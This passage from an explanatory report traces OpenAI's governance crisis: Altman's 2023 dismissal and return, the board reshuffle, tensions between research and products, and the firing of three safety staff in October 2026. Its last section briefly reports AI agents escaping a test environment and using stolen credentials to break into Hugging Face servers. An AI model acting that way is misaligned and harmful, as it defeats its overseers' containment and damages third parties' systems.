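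The theory explains the other three votes less well, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo did not work at OpenAI and had no position there to gain. They may have been defending their board seats, since Altman had tried to move D'Angelo out in April and Toner in October. But they could also reasonably have seen attempts to remove independent directors as part of the problem they were supposed to correct, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

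Complaints about how Altman managed people clearly mattered, even if ambition did not. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease "internal management challenges". In May 2024 Toner said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and given the board screenshots. A former director told Farrow and Marantz that the concern was "a practical inability to govern the company". Much of Sutskever's memo fits this description, since it was about who promised what to whom. These complaints also help explain why the directors stopped believing Altman, because if he told two executives opposite things, the directors had reason to doubt what he told the board.

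### How the explanations fit together

Most boards can check a chief executive's claims against audited accounts, sales figures and the share price, which will eventually reveal any exaggeration. Ron Conway, an investor who supported Altman, applied this kind of test when he said it was "hard to argue with the numbers".

OpenAI's directors could not tell from a product's revenue whether it endangered people, so they had to rely on what executives told them. Dismissing Altman because they distrusted him could therefore reflect a concern for safety, even if they had no objection to any particular product.

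Commercial growth could have made this worse. Every product launch, investment or partnership gave the board more to ask about and Altman more reason to want a quick, favourable answer. The evidence is stronger for some steps in this argument than for others.

| Step | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The directors relied on executives to tell them about launches and safety reviews | Documented | Former directors' testimony and the published review procedures |
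| Altman gave them wrong or incomplete information | Documented for several incidents, but his intent is disputed | Toner's request for the GPT-4 approvals and McCauley's testimony |
| The directors dismissed him because they no longer trusted him | Documented | Their statements and testimony, and WilmerHale's findings |
| They judged this more harshly because of what AI might become | Partly documented | Sutskever's testimony and Murati's text messages, with little about D'Angelo |
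| Commercial growth led Altman to withhold more | Inferred | The dates and subjects of the incidents |
| The board would have kept him if OpenAI had grown more slowly | Speculative | No direct evidence |

The dates only modestly support the idea that growth led Altman to withhold more. Three of the best-known incidents happened within a few weeks of ChatGPT's release, before OpenAI had a large consumer business: the launch itself, the assurance about GPT-4's features and the silence about India. Others date from autumn 2023, when Altman gave Murati wrong information about GPT-4 Turbo and misquoted McCauley to other directors. He was also recruiting people that autumn for a chip-making venture that would need tens of billions of dollars from Gulf states. One director believed that all of this happened "without any board knowledge".

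The chip venture fits the argument well, because OpenAI's demand for computing power had grown with its user numbers. The misquotation fits less well because Altman was annoyed about a research paper, although the regulator's investigation of OpenAI gave him a business reason to care about it. The directors also looked much harder at his behaviour in 2023 than before, so they would have found more incidents that year even if his habits hadn't changed.

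Those habits may have dated back to OpenAI's early years. By the time Amodei left in 2020, when the company was only starting to sell its models, he had concluded in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

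## How Altman returned, and who held power afterwards

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale later confirmed, but they kept him out for less than five days. Others also had power over the company. Employees could leave, investors could withhold money, and Microsoft owned the computers that OpenAI ran on. Most researchers and most people on the product side demanded Altman's return, which suggests that the two groups had not become opposing camps a year after ChatGPT's release.

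| November 2023 | Main events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board dismisses Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive. Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers resign. Thrive suspends the tender offer. |
| Saturday 18 | The directors agree in principle to resign and let Altman return, then miss the deadline for a deal. |
| Sunday 19 | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's Satya Nadella mediating. The board appoints Emmett Shear instead. |
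| Monday 20 | Microsoft announces a new research team under Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threaten to leave. Sutskever joins them. |
| Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 | The two sides agree on a new board, and Altman returns as chief executive. |

### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so employees could usually sell them only when the company arranged a sale. Thrive Capital had suspended a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation earlier in the year. If Altman returned, the sale would let many employees take out millions of dollars. Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, had known Altman for years and later said, "We just immediately went to war." The sale resumed once Altman was back.

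Researchers had as much reason as anyone to want that sale. Most people who joined before ChatGPT came from research or safety, and they received their shares when the company was worth far less, so they probably stood to gain more than a salesperson hired in summer 2023. Even Kokotajlo, who joined only in 2022, held shares worth about $1.7 million. The price of those shares depended on ChatGPT's growth, so even researchers who resented losing chips to ChatGPT could benefit from its success.

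Microsoft made quitting much less risky. It offered jobs with matching pay to anyone who left OpenAI, and it already had the computers they needed to continue their work. Hundreds of people could now credibly threaten to leave together. For the directors, this also meant a mass departure would not slow the development of AI, because the same people would build similar models inside an ordinary company with no nonprofit controlling it.

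Microsoft offered to match salaries, but this did not make up for employees' OpenAI shares, which would have lost most of their value if everyone left. Most employees therefore had more to gain from threatening to leave than from leaving. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, so it also had good reason to keep the company intact. It had no vote on the board, but it could make every alternative to Altman's return look worse. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman and Nadella worked on a statement together by text message, and that Nadella proposed the words "to ensure OpenAI continues to thrive".

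### Why 745 people signed

By the usual count, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 per cent) signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, though Field puts the number at over 750. About 25 people did not sign. The Superalignment team alone had about that many members when it closed the following spring, and the Research division was much larger, so most researchers must have signed. The letter is therefore not evidence that the product side outvoted research.

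Some of them were loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had treated him. Pachocki and two fellow researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned that Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Dozens more employees announced their resignations that Sunday, after the board chose Shear.

The board's silence made it hard to win support. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover, but the board's public statement gave no examples of what Altman had done. Hetzner reported that Toner did not speak about the dismissal at length until May 2024. Employees could not judge whether Altman's conduct justified the dismissal, but they could see the damage the dismissal was doing. More than 100 companies that used OpenAI's models contacted Anthropic, according to The Information, and Bloomberg reported that several investors considered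 valuing their stakes at zero.

Colleagues also pressured each other. Farrow and Marantz report that some people who hesitated received pleading calls and messages. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Refusing to sign became more conspicuous as the number of signatures grew, so the last hundred signatures are weaker evidence of people's opinions than the first hundred.

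Nobody has published a survey that separates these motives, and many people must have had several. The letter is good evidence that employees wanted the crisis to end with Altman's return, but weaker evidence that they trusted him, because Sutskever signed it days after voting to dismiss him for dishonesty.

In OpenAI's early years, a few employees stopped executives from seeking competing payments from governments by talking about quitting. Researchers could still threaten to quit in 2023, and the threat was powerful enough to bring down the board. But many of them now had a fortune tied to the company's growth, and they used the threat to restore Altman, who had overseen that growth as chief executive.

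### The executives' warning

According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's executives told the directors during the crisis that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that she had put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'".

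Toner's answer follows from the directors' duty to put humanity ahead of the company's survival. If OpenAI had been about to release something catastrophic, closing it would have served the mission. But the directors had not accused the company of that, and once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, OpenAI's collapse would have moved the research beyond the nonprofit's control. Her answer must also have sounded indifferent to executives whose careers and savings were at stake.

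Toner described the choice in more practical terms. One option was to undo the dismissal, which she called "Control Z", and the other was that "the company falls apart". She also said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her, which she regarded as an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

The executives knew the business well, and the staff letter suggests their warning was realistic. Their warning was also partly a threat, because they could help cause the collapse they predicted. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a short summary of the former directors' testimony, reports that Toner testified that the entire executive team was threatening to resign.

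### The call with Anthropic

Before they settled on Shear, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, one of its main rivals. Palazzolo reported at the time, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that the board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Sutskever testified that he remembered a proposal, on the Saturday or Sunday, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

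Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call with the directors. By Sutskever's account, they were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

Toner disputed this on X after the transcript came out. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not arranged the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, a summary of The Verge's reporting, quotes her as saying at the trial that making Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever disliked the idea so much that he could have mistaken the other directors' willingness to discuss it for support.

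Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but the Marketing AI Institute suggests that they involved the two companies' agreements with investors. If Microsoft's 2019 veto over mergers still applied, the directors would also have needed its permission. The talks began because the board needed a chief executive. They superficially resembled the charter's promise to assist a safer project, but nobody has said that Anthropic was close to AGI.

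### Why Sutskever and Murati changed sides

Sutskever, the chief scientist, apparently did not foresee that most of the Research division would turn against his decision. Keach Hagey wrote that he had expected his colleagues to cheer. He denied this under oath, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Reuters reported that he then avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire his colleagues.

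Altman's allies worked hard to change Sutskever's mind. Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with him at the office; he had officiated at the couple's wedding in 2019. By Monday he was saying that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal and was threatening to quit unless the board, including himself, resigned, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

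Sutskever has consistently said that he reversed course to save the company. "I didn't want it to be destroyed," he told the court in 2026, as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported. He still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal". Sutskever also had a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $5 billion by November 2025. He testified that he had not been worried about losing it, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth in 2023. But he already had that stake when he voted for the dismissal, so money alone is a poor explanation for his reversal.

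The independent directors kept their majority after Sutskever changed sides, since they still outnumbered him three to one. But they lost their only ally on the board who worked at OpenAI and could explain their decision to its researchers.

Losing Murati probably did the board more immediate damage. The directors had expected her to steady the company, but she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman and became unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive. Two outside technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly declined the board's offers of the job before Shear accepted it. Murati eventually signed the staff letter too.

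Murati's messages show that she was discussing Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's original decision, Field reports. She may have been keeping her options open. She could also have believed that her complaints about Altman were true but that dismissing him had been a disaster. Altman's side was also putting pressure on her. A person who knew about the conversation told Farrow and Marantz that Altman told Murati his supporters were looking for damaging information about her and others who had opposed him. Altman says he does not recall this.

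### The new board

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined as the third member. The departing directors secured an investigation of the allegations against Altman, which led to the WilmerHale review. The agreement was not a complete victory for Altman and Brockman, who did not immediately get their seats back. But McCauley later testified that she had worried about Taylor's deference to Altman when the board had considered him earlier.

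Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. OpenAI also appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The three new directors had much more experience of large organisations than the directors who had left, so they were probably better at scrutinising contracts and budgets. None of them was an AI researcher, but Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor, brought expertise in AI research when he joined a few months later.

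The new board had at least as much formal power over products as the old one. It could still dismiss the chief executive, and under the safety rules OpenAI published in December 2023 it could reverse a decision to release a model. But the directors now knew that if they dismissed Altman, most of the staff might leave within days. They could dismiss him only if they were willing to risk the company, which left them with milder measures such as delaying a launch.

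Not all of the new directors fully trusted Altman, either. Some told Farrow and Marantz that doubts about the WilmerHale review might create "a need for another investigation". Summers resigned in November 2025, after the disclosure of e-mails in which he sought Jeffrey Epstein's advice.

The restructuring of October 2025 brought the nonprofit and the business closer together. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company, and all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the people who must ensure that the business serves the nonprofit's mission therefore also oversee the business.

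### Research and products since 2024

Sutskever left in May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), and Pachocki succeeded him as chief scientist. In a farewell post reproduced by Fortune (2024), Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He later testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. His former teacher, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't". Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and Sutskever has not given this as his reason for leaving.

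Murati announced her departure in September 2024, alongside Bob McGrew, by then chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) noted that they were leaving just as Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Of the five people who had shared control of research in 2023, only Brockman and Pachocki remained ten months after Altman's return, and both had resigned in support of him. Research now had clearer leadership, but it had lost the two executives who had given the old board its evidence against Altman.

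Mark Chen, a longtime OpenAI researcher, later became chief research officer. On the product side, Simo moved from the board into management, and by April 2026 she was chief executive for "AGI Deployment". A former director was then running much of what the board was supposed to oversee. Farrow and Marantz report that several executives connected to OpenAI had suggested her as a successor to Altman.

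Complaints that ChatGPT was taking resources from research continued. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that current and former employees believed OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, had left the previous month to explore ideas he thought were hard to pursue at OpenAI. Chen rejected the criticism, saying that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power.

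Spending figures partly support Chen. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running its products. But the research spending included work on the next models for ChatGPT, so the employees could also be right that less was left for ideas with no obvious product. In that case, researchers had less freedom to choose how to use their compute.

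Employees also seem to have had less influence over how the technology was used. In early 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US military, Altman told employees who raised concerns that they could not decide which military operations were acceptable. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he said. At least two senior employees left. In a recent tax filing, OpenAI also left safety out of the description of its most significant activities, though earlier filings had included it. The company says its mission has not changed.

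### The dismissals of October 2026

It became public on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of an incident that July in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

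Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's e-mail. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

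On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information and warned that abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and feared it would instead use the case to end its work with METR or reduce evaluators' access.

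OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the evidence or connect the case to METR.

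Outsiders cannot tell who is right without that evidence. The three may have broken rules that OpenAI had good reason to enforce, and the company may also have enforced them more strictly against people who worked closely with outside evaluators. Wang's explanation differs from Korbak's, so the three dismissals may not share a single reason. The case is only indirect evidence about the balance between research and products, because neither side has described a dispute over a particular product launch.
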